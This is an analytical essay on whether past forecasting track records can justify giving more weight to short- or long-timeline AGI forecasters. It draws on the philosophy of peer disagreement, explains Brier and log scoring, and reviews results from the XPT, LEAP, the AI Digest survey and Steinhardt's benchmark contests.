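# Using past forecasting records to weight short- and long-timeline AI camps

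## The two camps, epistemic peers, and what a track record can show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can do most or all of the valuable work people do. Forecasters disagree widely about when it will arrive. They usually give their answer as a median, the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not to exist. People in the short-timeline camp have a median within the next few years, and those in the long-timeline camp have one decades away. Many people fall in between.

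Both camps have much the same evidence. They read the same company reports and the same scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks for AI systems), and they know each other's arguments well enough to write rebuttals. An outsider who can't settle the question on its merits might instead score each side's past predictions against what happened and give the better forecasters more weight.

The answer matters for ordinary decisions. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) pointed out that someone who expects AI to replace everything we do within a few years might sensibly try to build wealth before their skills lose their value. Someone who expects AI to amplify people should instead build skills now. Narayanan holds the second view, and thinks that anyone who wrongly acts on the first will have wasted perhaps the best time in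 history to learn.

### What the camps expect at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. According to FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, a comparison of published forecasts up to April 2026, two of the group's members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, then pushed their dates later during 2025 and moved them closer again in early 2026.

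In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues shortened their timelines again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" (SAR) will more likely than not arrive in 2027, which puts each of their medians in that year, as long as nobody deliberately slows development by much. An SAR arrives at roughly the point when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep the world's best human team and use no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put even odds on an SAR before 2029.

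They changed their minds mainly because of a report by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Lifland and colleagues interpreted this as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. They then projected forward in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI systems' "research taste" gives July or September 2027. Extending staff reports of their own productivity gains gives mid-2028. Their full model, filtered to match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027.

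An SAR only has to be good at AI research, so it isn't AGI. The group's closer equivalent to AGI is "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. The authors put the probability of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. The camp's best-known date is therefore for a narrower milestone than what most people mean by AGI.

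Others in the same camp expect slightly longer timelines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the probability of an SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under 50%", and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

The clearest numerical forecast from the long-timeline camp is in Erdil (2025), *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, written for the research group Epoch AI. His median for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years away, around 2045, and he gave about a 30% chance of it happening within ten years. He based this partly on revenue growth. He estimated that the world pays around $20 trillion a year in wages for work that people could do remotely. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, would reach that much revenue in seven or eight years if it kept growing exponentially, but such growth usually slows. Internet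 companies' revenue doubled every year through the 1990s, and then the growth rate fell by a factor of ten.

Erdil also argued from computing power. He thought AI systems would at first need at least as much computation as the people they replaced. On current price trends, and with $10 trillion a year of spending, he estimated that data centers would exceed the world's human brains in total computing power in about 20 years. Progress could be faster if AI sped up its own software research without needing much more hardware. Erdil called his arguments against this possibility "not very strong", but he still gave only about a 10% chance to a tenfold acceleration of this kind, lasting at least a few months, over the following decade.

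Erdil's figure dates from April 2025, and he may well give a different one today. Sceptics writing in late 2026 are mostly arguing about something slightly different. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepted that METR's report was evidence that AI is automating AI research. In his view, the report doesn't bear on the step from an SAR to TED-AI, which is the step people with long timelines usually dispute. They think progress outside AI research will have to wait for things like data that nobody has yet collected. Narayanan, in a note on a chart of automation inside Anthropic, made the related point that people can hand more and more tasks to AI without automating the whole process, because the work left between the tasks is hard to specify and still needs humans.

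Both camps could therefore be right about what they care about most. An SAR might arrive in 2027 while AGI, broadly defined, might still take until the 2040s. Someone who doubts the 2027 date also doesn't necessarily expect 2045, so they don't automatically belong to the long-timeline camp. Surveys such as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly questions experts, proven forecasters and the public, help supply the medians that essayists leave out.

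### Peers and equal weight

If you belong to one of these camps and learn that someone just as clever and well informed belongs to the other, should you change your mind? Philosophers have mostly studied this question through a simpler case, disagreement between epistemic peers. An epistemic peer is someone you have reason to think is as likely as you to be right about the disputed question, leaving aside the dispute itself.

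David Christensen gave the standard example of disagreement between peers in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Two friends in a group work out in their heads how to split a restaurant bill. One gets $43 each, the other $45. They have done this many times before, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Christensen thinks that each should now become much less confident and treat the two answers as about equally likely. This approach, called equal weighting, is the usual advice for peers, but not the only one.

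Adam Elga stated the rule more exactly in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). When you find that someone disagrees with you, your probability of being right should equal the probability you would have given, before thinking the question through, to being right if the two of you disagreed in these circumstances. For a peer, that probability is one half by definition. In forecasting, people usually apply this advice by averaging the two probabilities. If one camp gives 80% to AGI by 2030 and the other gives 10%, an onlooker who regards them as peers ends up at 45%.

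Elga defends the rule by arguing that rejecting it would let you credit yourself with a good record on no evidence. Suppose you and a peer judge a long series of questions and never learn any of the answers. If you could favor your own verdict a little each time you disagreed, you could conclude by the end that you had probably been right in most of the disagreements, and so were the better judge, without having checked any answers.

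The same thought lies behind a requirement that Christensen later named Independence. Under this requirement, your reason for treating an opponent as less reliable must not rest on the reasoning that led to your side of the dispute. The friend who got $43 can't say "she must have slipped, because the answer is $43". Likewise, Lifland can't mark Erdil down as a forecaster for doubting that progress in AI research will speed up further progress, and Erdil can't mark Lifland down for believing it, since that is more or less what they disagree about. An opponent's argument may be wrong, but saying so doesn't show that the opponent is less reliable, because the opponent can say the same about yours with equal confidence.

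Thomas Kelly objects that if one party reasoned better from the shared evidence, telling that party to split the difference discards the better reasoning. He has a point, but the person who reasoned badly usually feels just as sure, so the advice to stick to your view if you reasoned well is hard to follow. It also doesn't help an onlooker who can't check the reasoning.

Christensen allows for extreme cases. If the friend had said that each person's share was $450, more than the whole bill, you could dismiss her answer, because anyone can see that it makes no sense. Some sceptics treat short timelines a bit like the $450 answer. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) gives as his first general reason for doubt that crazy things rarely happen and that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. That seems a fair consideration about AGI, but I doubt it justifies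 demoting the people who expect AGI soon. The camps disagree partly about how surprising AGI by 2030 would be, whereas both diners know that a share can't exceed the bill. Williams doesn't use the argument to demote anyone, and he says that none of the sceptical arguments he knows of is decisive.

### Why a record looks like the right sort of reason

Past forecasts seem to pass the independence test, because people in both camps can look up whether an AI system reached a given score by the end of 2025 without first agreeing about 2030. The friends in the restaurant could likewise check their old disagreements with a calculator. If one of them had been right three times out of four, she could fairly put 75% on her answer tonight, as Elga's own rule requires. On this reading, the rule leads to equal weighting when nobody has a better record, and to performance weighting, which sets the weights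 by past forecasting scores, when somebody does.

Most readers belong to neither camp, so their problem is closer to the one Alvin Goldman took up in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), which asks how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. The novice can listen to the experts' arguments, but may not understand the premises. The novice can count how many other experts agree with each, but a hundred people who all copied their opinion from one person add little evidence beyond that person's opinion. This is a concern for both AI camps, whose members constantly read each other's work. The novice can also look at credentials, or at interests and biases. Finally, the novice can look at track records, which Goldman thought might be the best evidence of all.

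Goldman argued that a novice can sometimes judge an expert's track record, even though judging whether an expert was right seems to take expertise. A claim that a novice can't check at one time may be easy for him to check at another. A layman can't check an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse, for example, but on the predicted day he can see whether it happens. A forecaster who predicts many eclipses correctly has shown that she knows something, even to people who never acquire that knowledge.

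People already use track records to judge views about AI. FutureSearch's comparison favors learning from the forecasters it covers, who publish dates with confidence intervals, over more famous people who rarely make specific predictions, on the grounds that the former "have the best track records". It gives no scores to support that impression. Williams, who leans toward scepticism about how fast and how far AI will go, nonetheless thinks the forecasting record on capabilities seems to favor the people he is sceptical of. Mowshowitz is less interested in past predictive failures, which he wrote "are not what is important", though in the same passage he scolds people for updating months too late, which is a complaint about their forecasting.

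A serious objection to this draws on an example in Elga's paper. He imagines Ann and Beth, who are on opposite sides of the abortion debate. Ann can't easily judge Beth by her record on related moral questions, because they disagree about those too, and Ann will score Beth's answers by her own moral views. Elga concluded that Ann needn't treat Beth as a peer, because once Ann sets aside everything connected with the dispute, she may have no settled view about how reliable Beth is.

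AI forecasts are better off than that, because benchmarks resolve. But somebody still has to decide which resolved questions count, and that choice can reintroduce the dispute. One popular measure is the time horizon, the length of the tasks, in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. METR has charted it for years, and short-timeline forecasters rely on the chart. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google report about real work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the benchmark-based figure was 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicted the growth of the benchmark horizon. Someone in the short-timeline camp will count this as a hit. Someone who agrees with Naam will call it a correct prediction about the wrong thing, and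 will want to score forecasts of real work instead. Each chooses the record based on a view about what matters for AGI, which is a large part of what the camps disagree about.

Even people who broadly agree can get different impressions from forecasting records. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress had been slower than their own scenario predicted. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked at many groups over 18 months and found that nearly all of them had expected too little progress. The two findings are compatible, but someone who read only the first would trust a different camp than someone who read only the second.

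I don't think the objection is fatal, but it does mean that a factual record isn't necessarily neutral. The objection is weakest when both camps accepted a question as a fair test before anyone knew the answer, and strongest when one camp picked the question afterwards.

### Scoring a forecast

Calling a forecaster right or wrong is too crude when her forecasts are probabilities. If she gives an event a 20% chance and it happens, she hasn't been refuted, since events with a 20% chance happen one time in five.

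A track record can show whether a forecaster is calibrated, meaning that events she rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for her other probabilities. Calibration is desirable but not enough on its own. If half of a set of events happen, a forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in telling which events will happen. A calibrated forecaster who says 90% for half of them and 10% for the rest is far more informative.

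Scoring rules capture both qualities in a single number. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. On the events just described, the forecaster who always says 50% averages 0.25 and the bolder one averages 0.09. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is zero for a perfect forecast and more negative for worse ones.

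Both are *proper* scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster expects her best score when she reports the probability she believes. Under the Brier score, if she believes the chance is q and reports p, she expects a penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². The slope of this with respect to p is 2(p − q), which is zero only when p equals q, so reporting any other number raises her expected penalty. Many natural-looking scores are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and result, anyone who believed 60% would do best by saying 100%.

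Now take two forecasters and one event. One gives it 20% and the other gives it 60%.

| | Forecaster at 20% | Forecaster at 60% | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens: Brier score | 0.64 | 0.16 | |
| Event happens: log score | −1.61 | −0.51 | 3 to 1 for the 60% forecaster |
| Event doesn't happen: Brier score | 0.04 | 0.36 | |
| Event doesn't happen: log score | −0.22 | −0.92 | 2 to 1 for the 20% forecaster |

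The likelihood ratio in the last column is the probability one side gave to what happened, divided by the probability the other side gave it. If the event happens, the ratio is 60/20, or 3. Someone who initially thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right should now favor the second at 3 to 1, or 75%. The gap between their log scores, 1.10, is the natural logarithm of 3, so the scores carry the same information. For several independent events, you multiply the ratios (or add the log-score gaps), so three such results would give 27 to 1. If all three results reflected a single breakthrough, the combined ratio would be much nearer to 3.

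The Brier and log scores can differ in how much they penalize a miss, particularly on long shots. Suppose one forecaster gave an event 2%, the other gave it 20%, and it happened. The likelihood ratio is 10 to 1, far stronger than in the first example, yet the gap between their Brier scores is only 0.32, compared with 0.48 in that example. The Brier score penalizes people fairly lightly for saying "almost certainly not" and being wrong. The log score penalizes them much more, and a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that happens scores minus infinity, which no later success can offset. The dispute over AI timelines often depends on events that one side thought very unlikely, so the choice of score can change how badly the losing side appears to have done.

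The first step is to decide whose forecasts represent each camp and collect the ones that proved too slow as well as the ones that proved too fast. The next step is to choose questions that don't favor either camp in advance, score both camps on them, and check whether luck could explain the gap. The last steps, which make sense only after the others, are to ask how closely those questions resemble the arrival of AGI and to turn the scores into weights.

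## Deciding whose forecasts stand for each camp

Forecasters have to be sorted into camps before they are scored. Suppose a few hundred people forecast last year's benchmark results, and someone asks afterwards which of them represented the long-timeline camp. Supporters of the camp can pick cautious forecasters who did well, while opponents pick cautious ones who did badly, and both may describe each person accurately. The only protection against this is a membership list written before the results came in.

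Tournament organizers rarely define the timeline camps, because they usually want to know something else. They sort people by past accuracy or by profession, and readers then treat those groups as stand-ins for the camps, even though membership doesn't depend on when someone expects AGI. The most common comparison is between superforecasters and domain experts. Superforecasters are generalists with proven records, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) uses the label for people who finished in the top 2% in some year of a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, or who did very well on the public site Good Judgment Open. Domain experts are chosen for their knowledge of the subject.

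### Superforecasters on both sides

People tend to treat superforecasters as the long-timeline camp largely because of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 80 superforecasters and 89 experts who took part worked in teams and wrote out their reasons. One question was whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023), the median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance by 2030, and the median AI expert gave it 9%.

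If Bostrom affirms it by then, the likelihood ratio will be 9 to 1 for the experts. If he doesn't, it will be 99 to 91 for the superforecasters, which is hardly evidence. The question is still open, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the superforecasters also gave lower probabilities than the experts did to the AI benchmark results that followed. That might look like a loss for long timelines.

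But only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question, so their median is one person's answer. Those experts gave AGI a 46% chance by 2050, which puts their median somewhat beyond that year, and the superforecasters gave it 20.5%. Both groups therefore had medians decades away in 2022. By the definition used here, the XPT compared two groups within the long-timeline camp.

Even that ordering depended on how the institute worded the question. In the months after the tournament, it asked participants directly for the probability of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labor, or a transformation just as profound. The median superforecaster said 13%, less than superforecasters had given in the tournament to Bostrom affirming AGI by 2050. AI experts gave 20%, down from 46% on the earlier question. The two sets of answers don't strictly contradict each other, because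 more people answered the later question and its definition may be more demanding. But Hadshar also found a gap within the follow-up survey. About 26% of superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at half or more, while about 38% agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, so roughly one in eight would change camps depending on the wording.

By 2026, superforecasters no longer appeared to expect slower AI progress than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP surveys used a new panel, and the eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median AGI year of 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts. Superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the general public.

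AGI here meant a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then gave a year on the assumption that this happens. The median expert's probability was 80%, so the 2050 date leaves out a 20% chance of no agreement this century. Including that chance moves the date by which the expert's probability reaches 50% to somewhere in the late 2050s, interpolating between the 2050 median and the 2065 date for 75%. Either way, three years separate the groups, and both are in the long-timeline camp.

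Some of the change since 2022 comes from different people answering different questions, and some comes from people changing their minds. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who took both the first wave, in mid-2025, and the eighth, both groups raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040, and superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much. Superforecasters still expected slightly less impact than the experts did, although at that same point they expected faster progress on software tasks.

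A camp's forecast also depends on who is invited to make it. Nuño Sempere helped found Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with strong records. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, he notes that his group was fairly bullish on AI, while the forecasters the institute picked for the XPT were more bearish. In January 2023, Samotsvety (2023) gave AGI about a 30% chance by 2030, with a median of 2041. The XPT superforecasters gave it a 1% chance by 2030.

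Recruitment doesn't explain the whole gap. Samotsvety used a different milestone, a machine that could pass for human under hostile questioning, and it forecast after the release of ChatGPT, which came a month after the XPT closed. Still, people on either side of the timelines debate can cite a panel of good forecasters that supports them. Sempere suggests that people who do well on short-range questions may learn that things change more slowly than most people think, and may carry the habit of expecting slow change over to questions where it misleads them. Selecting for past accuracy could then also select for long timelines. But Samotsvety's record also comes mostly from questions that resolved within a year, so not everyone who does well on such questions can have this habit.

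### A survey that sorted people by their timelines

The AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, ran a survey that comes closer to what the procedure needs (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). From November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, anyone could forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Respondents could also give the year by which they saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning AI that can do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. In May 2025, well before the final results, the organizers said they would compare respondents with short and long timelines.

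The survey's organizers promoted it through their own Twitter accounts, mailing list and networks, and 421 people responded. Epoch AI, which analyzed the results, describes the respondents as fairly junior. About 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

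The main questions were about five benchmarks related to automating AI research. The last column below shows how often the outcome fell inside a respondent's 80% interval, the range the respondent gave an 80% chance of containing the outcome.

| Benchmark | Best score when forecasting began | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that held the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is an expert's reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
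| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

The median forecasts were accurate on two benchmarks, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and somewhat too high on SWE-bench Verified. The 80% intervals contained the outcome about 81% of the time on average, although only about 130 to 150 people gave usable intervals for each benchmark. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing, so the reported share of intervals that contained it may be based on the lower figure.

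The respondents did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion a year in combined annualized revenue, and the companies reached $30.4 billion. Only 57.7% of the respondents' 80% intervals included that figure. The survey materials gave an outdated starting point for OpenAI, but Epoch AI estimates that even a correct baseline and the fastest growth rate that respondents commonly assumed would have led to a forecast of only $19.2 billion. Respondents overestimated the share of Americans who would name advancing technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when about 0.6% did. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would rate its models as a high risk for helping to create biological, chemical or similar weapons, which it did.

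Epoch AI split the respondents by whether they expected HLMI by 2030 or later, then scored both groups on the benchmark questions, with higher scores being better. The earlier group averaged −0.014 and the later group +0.059, with medians of +0.023 and +0.088. The gap is tiny compared with the range of individual scores, which ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 39% of the time (p = 0.39).

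A null result can mean that two groups are equally good or that the test couldn't detect a difference. The p-value implies a standard error of roughly 0.085 for the gap, so the data fit anything from a lead of about 0.24 for the later group to a lead of about 0.09 for the earlier one. That rules out a large difference in average benchmark accuracy between the two halves of this sample. It is also weak evidence against the view that expecting HLMI by 2030 shows poor judgment about AI, and against the view that it shows special insight.

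The comparison was mostly between people who expected HLMI very soon and people who expected it fairly soon, so the later half of the sample wasn't the long-timeline camp. If half the respondents expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, about four in five of the later group had medians in the 2030s. Lifland, whose median was around 2031 at one point, would have been in that group. Erdil's 2045 forecast would have put him among the last 10% of respondents, at most about 42 people.

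Self-selection probably narrowed the difference further. People who expect AGI in the 2050s but follow the AI Digest closely enough to fill in its survey may not be typical of those who expect AGI that late, since they may have absorbed much of the same news and many of the same habits of extrapolation as the rest of the sample. If the survey had reached skeptical economists or robotics researchers, the later group might have done much worse or better, and we can't infer which from the null result.

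The benchmark questions may also have missed the disagreement. Respondents with earlier HLMI dates did tend to forecast higher benchmark scores, so the split reflected a real difference in outlook. But Epoch AI points out that someone can have long timelines and still expect rapid benchmark gains, because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to HLMI. It identifies this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil. Two people who differ in this way could earn identical forecasting scores on all five benchmarks and still be decades apart on AGI.

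This also weakens an inference that the AI Futures Project drew from the same data. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* observes that the respondents had a median HLMI date of 2030 and were about right on benchmarks, which "would naively indicate" that HLMI is roughly on track for 2030. The next sentence shows why the inference is naive, since respondents with later dates did about as well. Applied to them, the same reasoning would put HLMI on track for the mid-2030s.

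### Person, group, method or stated median

Sorting by person makes forecasts easy to attribute, since Kokotajlo's carry his name and a date. In the AI Digest survey he came 41st of 413 on the leaderboard, and 8th of the 138 people who forecast before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. His colleagues Jonas Vollmer and Thomas Larsen came 10th and 16th. These are good results for a group often accused of hype, although each of the three did worst on a benchmark where he predicted too much progress.

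These were, however, the staff members who chose to share their names. Lifland kept his own place on the leaderboard anonymous because he decided the outcomes and chose the scoring method. A handful of prominent people is also a poor sample of a camp. Some became prominent because an early forecast came true, and picking them for that reason lets past accuracy influence who represents a camp before people have been sorted into camps. People also change their timelines, so each forecast has to be counted under the view the person held when making it.

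Groups offer more people and steadier averages, but a group only helps if its members agree with one another more than with outsiders, and in LEAP they mostly don't. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between individual experts accounted for 51% of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. Differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists were small and rarely significant. When the panel forecast how much of the revenue from newly approved drugs in 2040 would come from AI-discovered ones, the top quarter of experts said more than half and the bottom quarter said less than 10%. A score for "experts" averages over people who disagree this widely, so nobody in either camp has to treat it as binding.

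Sorting forecasts by method, which some people prefer because a method stays fixed and researchers can rerun it on old data, doesn't reliably separate the camps. In an earlier review of published forecasts, Epoch AI found that inside-view models, which work out step by step what advanced AI would require, gave shorter timelines than outside-view models, which reason from how often comparable efforts have succeeded. But the inside-view model it found most compelling, Ajeya Cotra's estimate from the computing power of brains, had a median of 2052 for AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution, which today would put it firmly in the long-timeline camp. Hadshar reported that replacing some of Cotra's inputs with the XPT superforecasters' figures moves the median to about 2080. The inputs mattered more than the method, and people choose inputs partly according to how fast they think AI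 is moving.

That leaves the stated median, which is how this dispute already defines the camps. It works best when everyone answers the same question, with the same definition of AGI, at the time they make the forecasts that will later be scored. The AI Digest survey met all of these conditions. A better split would have left a gap between the camps, for example by comparing people with medians before 2030 to people with medians after 2045 and treating everyone else as a third group, but the survey had too few people with late medians. A future survey could recruit more of them, perhaps through Erdil, Narayanan and others whose readers doubt short timelines.

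Timing also matters within a survey. Before OpenAI announced o3, the median forecast for FrontierMath was below the 24% the company went on to report for the model. Afterwards, the median rose to somewhat above the final result. January respondents had evidence that December respondents lacked, so if one camp had tended to answer later, it would have looked better at forecasting than it was. Comparing early respondents only with each other, as the leaderboard ranks allow for Kokotajlo, removes that advantage.

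Comparing the groups' median dates for AGI under one definition catches most bad sorting before anyone is scored. If the medians aren't decades apart, the groups don't represent the two camps, even if their job titles differ. The XPT's experts and superforecasters fail this test because both groups' medians fall after 2050, and LEAP's fail because their medians are only three years apart. The AI Digest's two halves come closer to passing, but most of the later half would still have called AGI likely within fifteen years.

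It also helps to group the same people by a second reasonable rule and score them again. If superforecasters score worse than experts, but people with late medians score about the same as people with early ones, the first result is probably due to something specific to superforecasters rather than to long timelines. Their caution may come from training on geopolitical questions, so it shouldn't count against a long-timeline economist who has never entered a tournament.

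## Records of forecasts that were too slow

The case against the long-timeline camp's forecasting rests mostly on a series of benchmark contests that began in 2021, the XPT, surveys of AI researchers, and LEAP's forecasts for 2026. In all of them, most forecasters expected less progress in AI than there was. But none of the organizers sorted people by AGI date beforehand, so each record counts against the camp only if its forecasters expected AGI late. The median participants in the XPT and LEAP did, and so did the researchers in the surveys. The benchmark contests asked only about benchmarks and computing power, so it is less clear whether their forecasters did.

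### Steinhardt's benchmark contests

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who works on machine learning, set up a forecasting contest with his research group. Some 60 to 70 people took part through Hypermind, which pays forecasters according to their accuracy. They predicted the best score any AI system would have on each of four benchmarks by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks became well known. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems that are not multiple-choice, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. The other two tested video recognition and the classification of images altered to fool the system.

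| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Forecasters expected the best MATH score, 6.9% when the contest began, to nearly double within a year, but it rose sevenfold. They had not expected AI to pass 50% until 2025, and even that had seemed surprisingly early to Steinhardt, whose group built the benchmark. The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. However, the forecasters overestimated how well AI would do on altered images.

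The size of the MATH miss depended a lot on timing. Google announced Minerva, which scored 50.3%, on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had waited another day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high.

The forecasters had some excuses, since the prize money came to roughly $20 per person per question and Hypermind's interface limited how wide a range they could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety about $2,500 to forecast MATH for 2026, using software without that limit, and the 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of the team's 2026 forecast. Samotsvety was more bullish on AI than most groups of skilled forecasters. Lifland, who now has some of the shortest timelines, also entered the contest and later admitted that his MATH forecast had been poor. So the long-timeline camp was not solely responsible for this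 miss.

After the first results, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for the following June. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reported that the best scores had reached 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his distribution, so he had expected slightly more progress, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. The crowd forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, predicted slightly more progress than his, and he judged that it had done slightly better.

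Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month and could have read his predictions, but the MMLU result still fell far outside their range. Their median for MMLU was 72.5% when he pointed out that combining two existing systems would give 74.2%. They did better than him on MATH, because their range was narrower and still contained the result.

Later summaries have made this record sound more uniform than it was. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, says Steinhardt found that AI experts and superforecasters both systematically underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. The Hypermind crowd did so in 2022, but both the crowd and Steinhardt were fairly close on MATH in 2023. In the first year, his evidence about experts came from hallway conversations with researchers, not registered forecasts. He thinks experts do better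 when they write down numbers and can win a little money for being right.

The XPT's participants had also forecast MATH and MMLU, but for 2024, so Steinhardt compared them with a newer Metaculus forecast for that year. Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the MMLU score would pass the superforecasters' 95th percentile, a score they had given AI only a 5% chance of beating. For the AI experts' 95th percentile, the chance was 30%. On MATH, the chances were 25% and 15%. Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, followed by the XPT's AI experts, its superforecasters and finally Hypermind. It's risky to grade one forecast by another, but the XPT's two groups ranked in the same order once the results were known.

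Steinhardt had published his reasoning along with his numbers, so he could check whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had thought that known techniques might plausibly add 14 points to the MATH record, and it rose by about 18. Most of the improvements he listed did happen, though he forgot that developers usually also train larger models on more data. He warned that he had only two questions to go on. He and the Metaculus crowd had also made these forecasts just after the MATH record jumped by more than 40 points, so their good calibration shows that they learned quickly from a surprise, but not that they would have predicted Minerva.

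### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT opened in June 2022, just before the Minerva result, and 169 people took part. Hadshar gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but tables in the same series show 88 superforecasters answering the questions about AI risk. Hadshar's figures are almost certainly reversed, which would mean 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Only about 30 of the experts answered the AI questions as AI specialists, and the rest specialized in other threats, such as nuclear weapons and pandemics.

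Participants revised their forecasts over four stages, and the institute rewarded them for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Even so, neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

For questions about years after 2030, the institute couldn't wait for outcomes, so it used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters also predicted what the other participants would say and earned better scores the closer they came. Superforecasters did better than experts by this measure, and within both groups, people with high scores tended to give lower probabilities of catastrophe. Weights based on these scores in 2022 would have favored the more skeptical forecasters. But Hadshar notes that the superforecasters' lead came from predicting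 other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts, so the superforecasters may just have known one another well.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Four of these were about AI: one each on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts, and one on when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for high school students. AI reached that level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reported how much probability each group had given to the actual outcomes.

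| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave these outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did. An expert forecast of 43.5% for the QuALITY result was not a serious error, but the Olympiad result surprised nearly everyone. All four outcomes depended partly on the rapid improvement of language models, so they provide less evidence than four independent tests would.

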